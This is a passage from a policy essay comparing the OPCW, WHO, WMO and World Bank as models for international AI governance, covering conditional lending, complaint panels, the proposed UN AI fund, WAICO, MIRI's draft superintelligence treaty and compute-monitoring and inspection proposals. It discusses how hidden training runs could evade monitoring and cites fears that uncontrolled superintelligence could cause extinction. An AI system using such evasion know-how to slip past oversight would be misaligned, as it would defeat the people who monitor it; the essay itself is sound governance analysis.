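A lender for AI would do best with conditions that are easy to check and hard to reverse. It could pay for a national computing centre in stages, with one payment after the government set up an office for reporting incidents, another after it trained the staff, and another after it passed its first test of the reporting system. Cloud access would give the lender more control than cash, because a provider can grant access month by month and stop if the recipient breaks the rules, whereas a government that has received a loan can spend it. Chips delivered to the recipient's own building would offer less control than cloud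 access.

The Bank itself would have trouble demanding AI safety rules. Its articles forbid it to interfere in members' politics and allow it to consider only economic factors. Its lawyers have interpreted "economic" broadly enough to cover corruption, and could probably extend it to AI accidents that threaten a power grid or a banking system. They would find it harder to justify limits on military AI as economic.

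### Friends, board members and a falsified ranking

The Bank has not applied its conditions evenly. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* reports that several studies suggest American allies get more favourable programmes from the Bank and similar institutions. Christopher Kilby's *The Political Economy of Conditionality* (2009) examines how strictly the Bank enforced its conditions and finds that payments on reform loans depended less on economic performance when the borrower voted with the United States at the UN.

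Temporary seats on the UN Security Council offer a cleaner test of political influence, because countries rotate through them for reasons that have little to do with their need for loans. *Development Aid and International Politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) compared 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that countries on the Council received more Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker, 2010) found that developing countries received roughly twice as much IBRD money while they sat on the Bank's board. It found no such effect at IDA, which allocates most of its money by formula.

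The IDA result suggests a remedy for an AI fund, which could publish a formula for sharing out compute and leave its board little room to adjust individual awards.

Dependence on large members can also distort what an institution measures. The Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported that Bank leaders had pressed staff to improve China's place in the ranking published in 2017, while the Bank was asking members, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, denied acting improperly. The Bank abolished the ranking. An AI body that tested American and Chinese models while asking those countries for chips would face the same temptation, which is a reason to keep its evaluators separate from its fundraisers.

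### Complaints from residents and blacklists for firms

In the 1980s the Bank financed a dam on India's Narmada river that displaced many thousands of people. An independent review in 1992 found that the Bank had disregarded its own rules on resettlement. In September 1993 its directors created the Inspection Panel, in which three experts examine complaints from people whom a Bank project has harmed or may harm.

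Two or more residents can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel without their government's consent. The panel asks the Bank's managers for a response, decides whether the complaint is eligible and recommends whether to investigate. If the directors approve an investigation, the panel visits the area and reports whether the Bank broke its own policies. The managers then propose remedies. The panel cannot stop a project or award compensation, but a complaint can draw attention to harm that both the borrower and the Bank would prefer to overlook. In Uganda, residents complained that workers on a Bank-financed road had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its financing in 2015, and the panel later found serious failures in the Bank's supervision.

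The IFC and MIGA have a separate office for complaints. According to Bretton Woods Project (2026), the World Bank Group had decided by the summer of 2026 to merge its accountability mechanisms.

Courts offer little further recourse. Fishermen and farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the IFC in the United States over a coal power station it had helped finance. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that international organisations do not have absolute immunity, but lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at issue took place mainly in India.

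A similar panel would suit an AI fund. Suppose the fund pays for software that checks welfare claims and wrongly stops payments to hundreds of families. The families could ask the panel whether the fund had tested the software in their language and provided a way to appeal, as its own rules required. The panel would be less useful for frontier risks because people endangered by a hidden fault in a model, unlike villagers who can see a dam, may not learn of the danger until it causes harm.

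The Bank can also punish companies directly by barring them from its contracts for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstructing an investigation. Its investigators bring the evidence to a sanctions officer, and the firm can appeal to a board of outside judges and lawyers. The Bank needs to show only that misconduct is more likely than not, a lower standard than a criminal court's. A typical ban lasts at least three years and ends when the firm has improved its controls. Since 2010 the Bank and four regional development banks have generally enforced one another's bans of more than a year.

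The Padma Bridge in Bangladesh shows how far these powers reach. In 2012 the Bank cancelled a $1.2 billion credit for the bridge because it believed employees of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, had conspired with officials over a contract. In 2013 it barred a subsidiary of the company, along with more than 100 affiliates, for up to ten years. A Canadian court acquitted three men in the case in 2017 after excluding wiretap evidence. By then Bangladesh was already building the bridge with its own money and a Chinese contractor, and it opened in 2022. Cancelling the loan did not stop the project because the government could pay for it without the Bank, but the ban hurt SNC-Lavalin, which depended on such contracts.

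### The Bank as trustee

The Bank also holds money for funds that others govern. As trustee, it receives donors' contributions, invests them until the fund needs them, and pays them out as the fund's board instructs. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria uses the Bank this way. Donors trust the Bank's accounts, and a new fund saves the time and cost of building its own treasury.

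The Pandemic Fund, which began in 2022, pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in developing countries. On its board, donor governments as a group have nine votes, governments eligible for its grants have another nine, and foundations and civil society have three between them. The fund uses the World Bank's financial services but does not allot votes by the Bank's voting shares. In its first round it awarded $338 million to projects in 37 countries, from requests totaling more than $2.5 billion.

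The Bank is not neutral in this arrangement, because it hosts the Pandemic Fund's secretariat and is also one of the organisations that carry out the projects, so it can receive the money it looks after. Donors can also reduce their contributions if they dislike the board's decisions, since equal votes don't oblige them to give.

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has raised money through bonds whose sale the Bank manages. Donor governments back the bonds with legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. Gavi gets the money from the sale at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) says the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years of using them, and suggests similar ones for AI.

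### The proposed Global Fund for AI

In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence called for an AI fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for financing options, which he published in July 2025.

His report sorts countries into five levels, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop frontier models. The fund would start with the lowest level, paying for a minimum of skills, data, compute and existing models, and for a national strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of these countries reach the next level within two to four years. A committee of donors, UN agencies and recipients would guide the spending, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund could release money as countries met agreed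 targets.

All the contributions would be voluntary. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and the report also suggests that technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, the donations would have to apply to $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. The report compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments impose that charge on passengers, while a platform could stop donating whenever its profits fell.

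At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN Geneva (2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Global Issues' *AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for a related UN network. The Barbados summit in November, which proposed the shared pools of chips, also called for more investment, according to Xinhua, but that call does not commit anyone to pay. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will probably have to find the donors.

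Other announcements are for larger sums, such as the $60 billion AI fund that an African summit resolved to create in 2025. The UN report warns that several such announcements did not identify a source for the money, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the recent ones.

The World Bank already finances some of the infrastructure AI needs. In 2024 it approved a programme of up to $2.48 billion to bring internet access to about 180 million people in eastern and southern Africa over eight years. With the African Development Bank, it aims to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. The IFC agreed in 2025 to lend $100 million to Raxio, a company that builds data centres in several African countries. Such centres typically draw a few megawatts, compared with hundreds at the largest AI sites, so they can run models for local hospitals and businesses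 but could not train a frontier model.

The Bank could do much of the AI fund's work, since it has staff in the countries concerned and can lend far more than $3 billion. But recipients might prefer a separate fund in which they had an equal vote. If the Bank served as that fund's trustee, recipients would have their equal vote and the UN would not have to set up another treasury.

### What a lender can ask of the AI leaders

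The Bank's leverage over a borrower depends on how much the borrower needs its money. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Bank halted all its programmes in Russia, which had received no new loans since 2014. The halt had no visible effect on the war. Russia still holds 2.74 per cent of the IBRD's votes.

Borrowers who do need money also gain from having another lender. In *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), Diego Hernandez found that the Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans to African countries between 1980 and 2013 when they also received Chinese aid. The same could happen with AI. If a fund offered American models under strict conditions, a government could download a Chinese model with no conditions instead. The fund would have more influence when offering large amounts of compute, which is harder to copy, but China and the United States could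 still compete for customers by setting looser conditions.

Neither of the leading AI countries needs such a fund. The UN report says that they "may not need foundational support", but that their developers still want varied data, examples of use and access to foreign markets. American policy makes inducements even less likely to work. In a speech to the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States and China have nonetheless made a narrow agreement on AI incidents. Neither needed a grant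 to do so, which suggests that a shared danger may persuade them to cooperate when money would not.

Recipients could try to use developers' interest in their markets as leverage. A fund that buys AI services for 60 countries could require every supplier to let outside evaluators test its models and to report serious incidents. It could also blacklist any supplier that deceived the evaluators. Unlike the vaccine makers that sign contracts with the WHO, AI developers would not depend on the fund for materials, so the contract would have to be commercially worthwhile for them.

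A $3 billion fund spread over several years would spend only part of its money on frontier models. Losing that business would matter little to a large developer, although it might matter to a small one. The Bank's blacklist is powerful because five development banks enforce it and many construction firms depend on them. To put similar pressure on frontier developers, members would have to apply an AI blacklist to their own public contracts. A developer that could no longer sell to ministries, hospitals and armed forces in the European Union, India and Brazil would have a strong reason to cooperate. Those governments could adopt the rule without a vote in Washington.

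## New and proposed AI bodies that draw on these organisations

Some governments are building an AI organisation without the United States. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose announced work includes training and technology sharing but no inspections. Researchers have proposed much stronger bodies, including one that copies the OPCW's three organs with almost the same names.

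### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and will host it in Shanghai. The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam then signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

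The United States did not sign. Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia are outside the European Union, and no EU government has yet been publicly identified as a founder. WAICO includes one of the two leading AI countries and a large group of states that mostly want access to the technology.

After the signing, China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). In November, China was still working to bring the organisation into operation.

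Xinhua reported that the agreement covers WAICO's aims, functions, organs, decision procedures and membership, but did not describe how members will vote or what they will pay. Members are to follow the principle of sovereign equality, which usually means one vote each. Even with equal votes, China would still have advantages as the host and as the member with the most AI technology to offer.

WAICO's first priority is to help countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also try to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and will support the UN's work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists three technical tasks: harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

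Of the four older organisations, WAICO most resembles the WMO, which also sets technical standards and helps members that lack equipment. But the WMO works because even its richest members need everyone else's observations. China can develop AI without data from Togo, so WAICO will depend more on China's willingness to help. China has reason to help, because countries that train their engineers on Chinese systems may later buy those systems.

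Chinese officials also promise that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. This helps explain how China went from a proposal to a signed treaty in less than a year. It also means WAICO, as its founders describe it, would do little about a dangerous model, especially a Chinese one.

WAICO's supporters emphasise representation. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in global AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023 and said that every nation needs a seat at the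 table.

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a much larger role for WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). It would be a treaty body that sets binding safety standards for civilian AI and monitors whether states comply. States would start with a general convention and add protocols as they agreed on more. Separate bodies under their own protocols would pool compute and evaluate frontier models, and richer members would pay into a technology transfer fund. An advisory council would give governments, developers and the communities that AI affects an equal voice.

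WAICO might develop in this direction, as the IAEA did when it gained broader inspection powers decades after its founding. But states that joined on a promise of few constraints would have to agree to new ones, and many of them may by then rely on Chinese models. Trust is a more immediate problem, because a safety evaluation from an organisation in Shanghai would probably not reassure the US government about a Chinese laboratory, and the Chinese government would likewise doubt a favourable report on an American laboratory from an agency in Washington.

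### An agency to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the United States and China to lead an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Its researchers believe that developers do not know how to control such a system and that building one with methods like today's would probably lead to human extinction. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that makes this case, includes a draft treaty whose Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA).

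The draft cites the OPCW as a precedent, and the body it proposes would look very similar from outside. The two differ most in how their councils work.

| | OPCW | ISIA in the website draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | All members, one vote each, meets every year | The same |
| Council | 41 elected members, with 16 seats for states with large chemical industries | 15 members: five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region |
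| Ordinary council decisions | Two-thirds of all members on matters of substance | A majority |
| Director-general | The plenary appoints, for four years, renewable once | The council appoints and can recall, by two-thirds; same term |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it | Goes ahead only if a majority of the council approves |
| Changing technical limits | About a year, even if nobody objects | The director-general can act at once, for 30 days |
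| Money | Dues based on the UN scale | The same, with a floor and a ceiling, plus voluntary contributions |

The draft gives the five permanent members seats but no vetoes. The ten elected members could outvote them on every question, including the choice of director-general. This would remove the kind of veto that protected Syria at the Security Council, but the United States and China would have to let other countries order inspections of their most valuable laboratories.

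The rule on challenge inspections is weaker than the OPCW's. An accused government on the council could block an inspection if all 15 members were present and seven others declined to support the inspection. Article III does not bar the accused from voting. Governments that wanted to avoid a quarrel could abstain, which would help the accused, whereas abstentions at the OPCW help the inspectors.

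Blocking an inspection by boycott would be even easier. The council needs ten members present to make a decision, so any six could prevent an inspection by staying away. Drafters could fix this by copying the OPCW's rule, perhaps with an exception for requests that came with no evidence.

ISIA's rules on technical limits suit AI better than the OPCW's do. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could immediately lower the amount of compute allowed for training, widen the definition of a monitored cluster of chips or restrict a new area of research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Members would try to reach consensus for 24 hours, then decide by a majority of those voting. Because the director-general could use this power to stop a company's work overnight, the council's ability to dismiss the director-general matters more than it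 would at the OPCW.

MIRI also published a version with a much smaller council. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose starting with only two members, the United States and China, and letting others with significant power over AI development join later. They argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve a change. A July 2026 version with the same title (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) still relies on a coalition led by these two countries.

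The two leading countries might not sign the treaty proposed in the website draft. The smaller council in the later design is more realistic about power, but a council of two can form a majority only if both agree, so either country could refuse an inspection of its own sites. The 2025 paper partly addresses this by supporting each government's independent efforts to check on the other, including through its intelligence services.

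The agreement itself would sort training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they need:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and some existing models exceeded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Developers could keep running models like these but could not train new ones at that scale.

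A compute limit cannot freeze capabilities if algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues cited a tenfold fall in the required compute every two years. At that rate, a developer could match gpt-oss-120B within the limit after about 17 months. MIRI's agreement therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover such research. Enforcing this ban would be much harder than inspecting a chemical plant, because a few people with a modest number of chips can work on an algorithm, and reviewers would have to judge whether a promising idea was dangerous before anyone had tried it.

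To enforce the compute limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track every new one from the factory, and move chips into places where it could monitor their use. It would draw on sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence, challenge inspections and tips from employees. Monitors would first have to tell whether chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. States that refused to cooperate would face sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on chip exports. If necessary, the coalition could disrupt a superintelligence project.

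Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to take part because a smaller agreement would not last. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough judgements about a race that has since sped up, but they explain why the group would sanction countries that stayed out.

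The paper acknowledges that a halt would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, expose some secrets to inspectors and open some routes to authoritarian control. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Readers who put the danger much lower, or who think alignment research needs more capable models to advance, will weigh these drawbacks differently. The paper also concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

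### Inspections that no government has to request

OPCW members have been so reluctant to demand challenge inspections that none ever has, and ISIA's members would probably be reluctant too. A proposal from Uppsala University in Sweden would let unusual data, rather than a member's demand, trigger an inspection. The proposal came out of a two-day research exercise in April 2026, in which about 60 arms control specialists, students and young researchers examined a database of past agreements.

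The database covers agreements from 1959 to 2015 and contains 99 verified compliance mechanisms. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues say these mechanisms come from 31 agreements, while another team from the exercise counts 33. The two teams agree on the figures for who does the inspecting.

| Who inspects | Agreements between two states | Agreements among several states |
|---|---|---|
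| The parties inspect one another | 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| An international body inspects | 3 of 61 (5%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

International bodies run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms but nine of the 13 that involve challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspector's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. That is plausible, although 13 is a small number. The database also records what kinds of mechanism states agreed to, not whether these caught anyone cheating, and states may agree to a mechanism without using it, as they have with the OPCW's challenge inspections.

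In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, mainly because of the OPCW's experience with private industry. They would add a monitoring network inspired by that of the CTBTO, which has 337 facilities around the world to detect nuclear tests. They examine what inspections such a treaty would need, but not whether the United States and China would accept it.

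This Global AI Monitoring Network would do most of the work. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteered from their own equipment. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a member asked or when the data looked wrong. An anomaly in computing activity could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without a government having to make an accusation.

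If a company declared a data centre that needs 40 megawatts but the local grid supplied it with 150, the network would flag the difference and the organisation would ask the host government to explain it. The company might, for example, have added a second building for ordinary customers. If the answer did not satisfy the inspectors, they would visit. None of this would require a rival government to reveal its intelligence.

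False alarms would be common. In a hypothetical example, the network monitors 1,000 sites, one of which hides a banned training run. If each year it has a 90 per cent chance of flagging that site and a 2 per cent chance of flagging each of the others, it would flag about 20 compliant sites a year. Inspectors could manage 20 extra visits, since the OPCW carries out more than 200 a year. The false alarms might help, because governments would be less embarrassed by a visit if most visits found no violation.

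A more serious flaw in the comparison with nuclear testing is that a training run sends out no signal like the seismic waves from an underground explosion, which foreign instruments can detect without the tester's help. Governments control much of the data on their power grids, and a company with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer readings from its chips. Satellites can detect a large building and its cooling equipment, but not what the computers inside are calculating. The network would work best at declared sites, and for hidden ones it would need chip sales records and national intelligence.

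Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty with many members could include promises not to interfere with that intelligence gathering or hide certain activities from it, so that governments could legally watch for signs that the organisation's own network missed. American and Soviet negotiators made similar promises about each other's satellites during the Cold War. In the database, all ten promises of non-interference and all seven bans on concealment come from agreements between two states.

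They also found that international inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect one another. Rival states can also monitor each other continuously. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A similar permanent team could monitor a large data centre, though it would need to track network traffic instead of trucks.

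Staffing an international AI agency would be expensive. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. If the agency paid 100 inspectors $500,000 each, their salaries would total $50 million, more than half of the OPCW's annual budget. It could pay less and borrow experts from national AI institutes, but governments might try to influence the experts they lent. Adopting the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, which already causes that organisation to lose experienced staff, would make staffing harder.

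The two Uppsala teams disagree about where to begin. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral agreements insufficient and want a new inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues want governments to oversee laboratories under bilateral agreements first, while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Starting with bilateral agreements is easier because only two governments need to agree, and it could test the monitoring methods before 190 states had to pay for them. But two rival states would have no neutral body to settle a dispute over what an inspector saw.

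### Certifying countries instead of companies

All these inspectors would need access to laboratories that guard their secrets closely. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would avoid the need for most of that access by checking whether a country's rules and regulators met agreed minimum standards, then certifying the country as a whole. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies, so a state could keep foreign officials away from its developers' models.

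The proposed IAIO is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. The IAIO could also monitor companies directly for governments that asked, which would suit poorer states without their own experts. Its board would include countries with frontier developers, countries without them, technical experts and civil society.

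As a penalty, certified countries would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or were made using it. They could also stop selling advanced chips to those countries. Ho and colleagues suggested the same import ban in the same year, and Lewis Ho worked on both papers. The chemical weapons treaty also restricts trade with non-members, but only in listed chemicals.

Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the burden of enforcing them. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. If Brazil were certified but kept buying from an uncertified neighbour, it would risk losing its own certificate and its access to every other certified market. Governments normally have to coordinate to enforce rules, but under this scheme they would have to coordinate to stop enforcing them. No state could veto the penalty, because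 each country would apply it under its own law.

The import ban would be hard to apply at a border. A customs officer can find a banned chemical in a drum but cannot tell by inspecting a car which AI model its designers used. Importers could demand statements from suppliers, as they do about forced labour, but a factory could use a downloaded model without disclosing it. The ban would be even harder to apply to services, since programmers and accountants in an uncertified country could sell work that AI had done without shipping anything. The ban on chip exports is more practical because few companies make the most advanced chips.

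The scheme also depends on who joins first. If the United States stayed out, other members would have to refuse almost everything that American companies make with AI, and most would give in before the United States did. If the United States or China joined, the threat against smaller countries would be strong. The paper suggests that a small group of countries might start the organisation and admit others over time, and that governments could agree on its structure within six months of a global summit.

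The proposal excludes military AI because dangers were expected to appear first in civilian systems and rules for armed forces were expected to take longer to negotiate. It defines military and intelligence systems as those built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, so a government could take over a frontier project, call it a defence programme and remove it from the IAIO's standards without losing its certificate.

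### What public figures and governments asked for in late 2026

In September 2026, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, called on governments to act on AI as they had on nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Their article in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) carries weight because Üzümcü ran one of the model organisations. His experience supports both hope and considerable caution, because under him the OPCW supervised the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile while Assad's government kept another one hidden.

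Singapore made a more specific proposal nine days later. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards and perhaps an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for communications. He wanted thorough testing of systems before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. Unlike MIRI, he considered it too late for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

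A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the difficult obligations to later agreements. This makes it easier for states to join but can delay the most important rules. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and agreed on the first binding emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. A similar delay would put the first binding AI limits in about 2040. Singapore could shorten the delay by negotiating the first protocol alongside the convention, though it has not said what that protocol should contain or whether a new agency would have inspectors.

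Other governments also want binding rules. At the same session, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework. More than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. Garekar reported that it asks for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. Signatories would still have to decide which body should exercise that oversight and what it could do about a developer in a country that had not signed.

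On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That is enough time to agree on principles or widen the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, but probably not to negotiate, ratify and staff an inspectorate. He did not specify whether the framework would be binding, and his successor will have to lead the talks.

A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

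The G20 is a practical place to start because it includes the United States, China and only a few other governments. But it has no permanent secretariat to receive incident reports or carry out checks, and its declarations do not bind its members. Britain would have to give those tasks to another organisation, perhaps the network of national AI institutes, of which China was not a founding member. Britain has not yet said who would do the independent checking, or what would happen to a government that signed the compact and then failed to report an incident.

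## How the four organisations compare as models for AI

None of the four organisations can force a powerful state to do anything. They influence governments and companies in other ways, which the table lists alongside their voting, funding and powers.

| | OPCW | WHO | WMO | World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main function | Checks that members keep a ban on chemical weapons | Warns of dangerous diseases and coordinates the response | Coordinates the exchange of weather data | Lends and gives money to governments |
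| Votes | One per member | One per member | One per member | Mostly by shares or donations |
| Source of money | Dues | Mostly voluntary contributions, many of them earmarked | Two-thirds dues, most of the rest voluntary | Bonds, repayments and donors' pledges |
| Binding powers | Members must declare sites and admit inspectors | Regulations bind members that do not opt out; emergency advice binds nobody | Technical regulations, unless a member finds them impracticable | Loan agreements |
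| Reach over firms | Inspects plants, through their governments | Contracts with vaccine makers | Almost none | Contract terms, and bans for fraud or corruption |
| Response to non-compliance | Can suspend a member's rights or refer the case to the UN | Asks for an explanation and can tell other members | Persuades, and helps poor members pay for equipment | Can stop paying |

### Where their influence comes from

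The OPCW relies on inspections and trade limits, and the WHO relies on warnings that other governments choose to act on. WMO members need one another's measurements, and the World Bank can withhold money.

American policy since 2025 gives a rough idea of how well these methods keep a powerful member. The United States left the WHO, whose public warnings it can still read, but stayed in the WMO, whose data it needs, and in the World Bank, where it can veto some amendments. It also stayed in the OPCW but fell behind on its dues. These are the choices of one government, which had other grievances against the WHO, but they fit the idea that leading powers stay where they hold a veto or get something they cannot easily replace. An AI body would have little to offer the United States or China that they could not build themselves, so its founders might have to offer them a veto. That would make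 the two countries more likely to join but the body a much weaker regulator.

The organisations penalise members more readily for unpaid dues than for breaching their other obligations. A member that falls two years behind at the OPCW or the WMO can lose its vote under a standing rule, whereas suspending Syria over its chemical weapons took a contested vote at the OPCW. An AI treaty could apply standing rules to safety duties too. For example, a member that missed the deadline for declaring its data centres could lose access to shared compute until it filed the declaration, without anyone having to accuse it.

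Voting rules would be harder to settle. According to Forethought, about 45 per cent of 266 organisations in the decades after the Second World War decided by majority, 35 per cent by unanimity and 20 per cent by weighted votes. Security organisations are more likely to require unanimity, though the OPCW is an exception. Unanimity protects each member from being overruled by the others, but it slows decisions. Governments that see frontier AI as a national security issue may demand unanimity in an AI body, which would let any single member block action.

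### From first talks to a working organisation

| | Negotiations began | States agreed on the text | Work began | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | July 1944 | July 1944 | June 1946 | 2 years |
| WHO | April 1945 | July 1946 | April 1948 | 3 years |
| WMO | 1946 | October 1947 | March 1950 | About 4 years |
| WHO's current alarm rules | May 1995 | May 2005 | June 2007 | 12 years |
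| OPCW | 1980 | September 1992 | June 1997, with the first inspections | 17 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. American officials had been drafting plans for the Bank since 1942, weather services had cooperated since the 1870s, and diplomats had discussed a chemical weapons ban since the late 1960s. Even so, the organisations of the 1940s took two to four years, while the OPCW and the current health regulations, which reach further into members' own affairs, took more than a decade.

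Leading AI companies in 2026 release new models every few weeks or months, so even a negotiation as quick as the Bank's would outlast several generations of them. A compute limit that negotiators wrote into a first draft could also be useless by the time inspectors arrived, because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, it would fall to a millionth of its initial level in the 12 years that the health regulations took, though the trend may not last that long.

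Talks also tend to slow down as more countries join and the stakes rise. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. In AI, a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know much more than governments. According to the paper, either condition makes treaties on new technology especially hard to negotiate.

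China's new AI organisation reached the signing stage much faster, but it requires little of its members, and 16 months after the proposal China was still working to open it.

### Faster routes

States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before enough of them have ratified it. GATT started this way in 1948, while its members waited for a planned International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and the provisional arrangement lasted 47 years, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it. In September 2013, Syria promised to apply the chemical weapons treaty at once, and inspectors reached Damascus two weeks before Syria's membership took effect.

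A preparatory body can also start work before its treaty comes into force. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its preparatory commission has still built and run most of the monitoring network, but it cannot carry out the on-site inspections the treaty provides for. Governments could likewise begin sharing AI incident reports and test methods within months, but the right to enter another country's data centres would probably have to wait for ratification.

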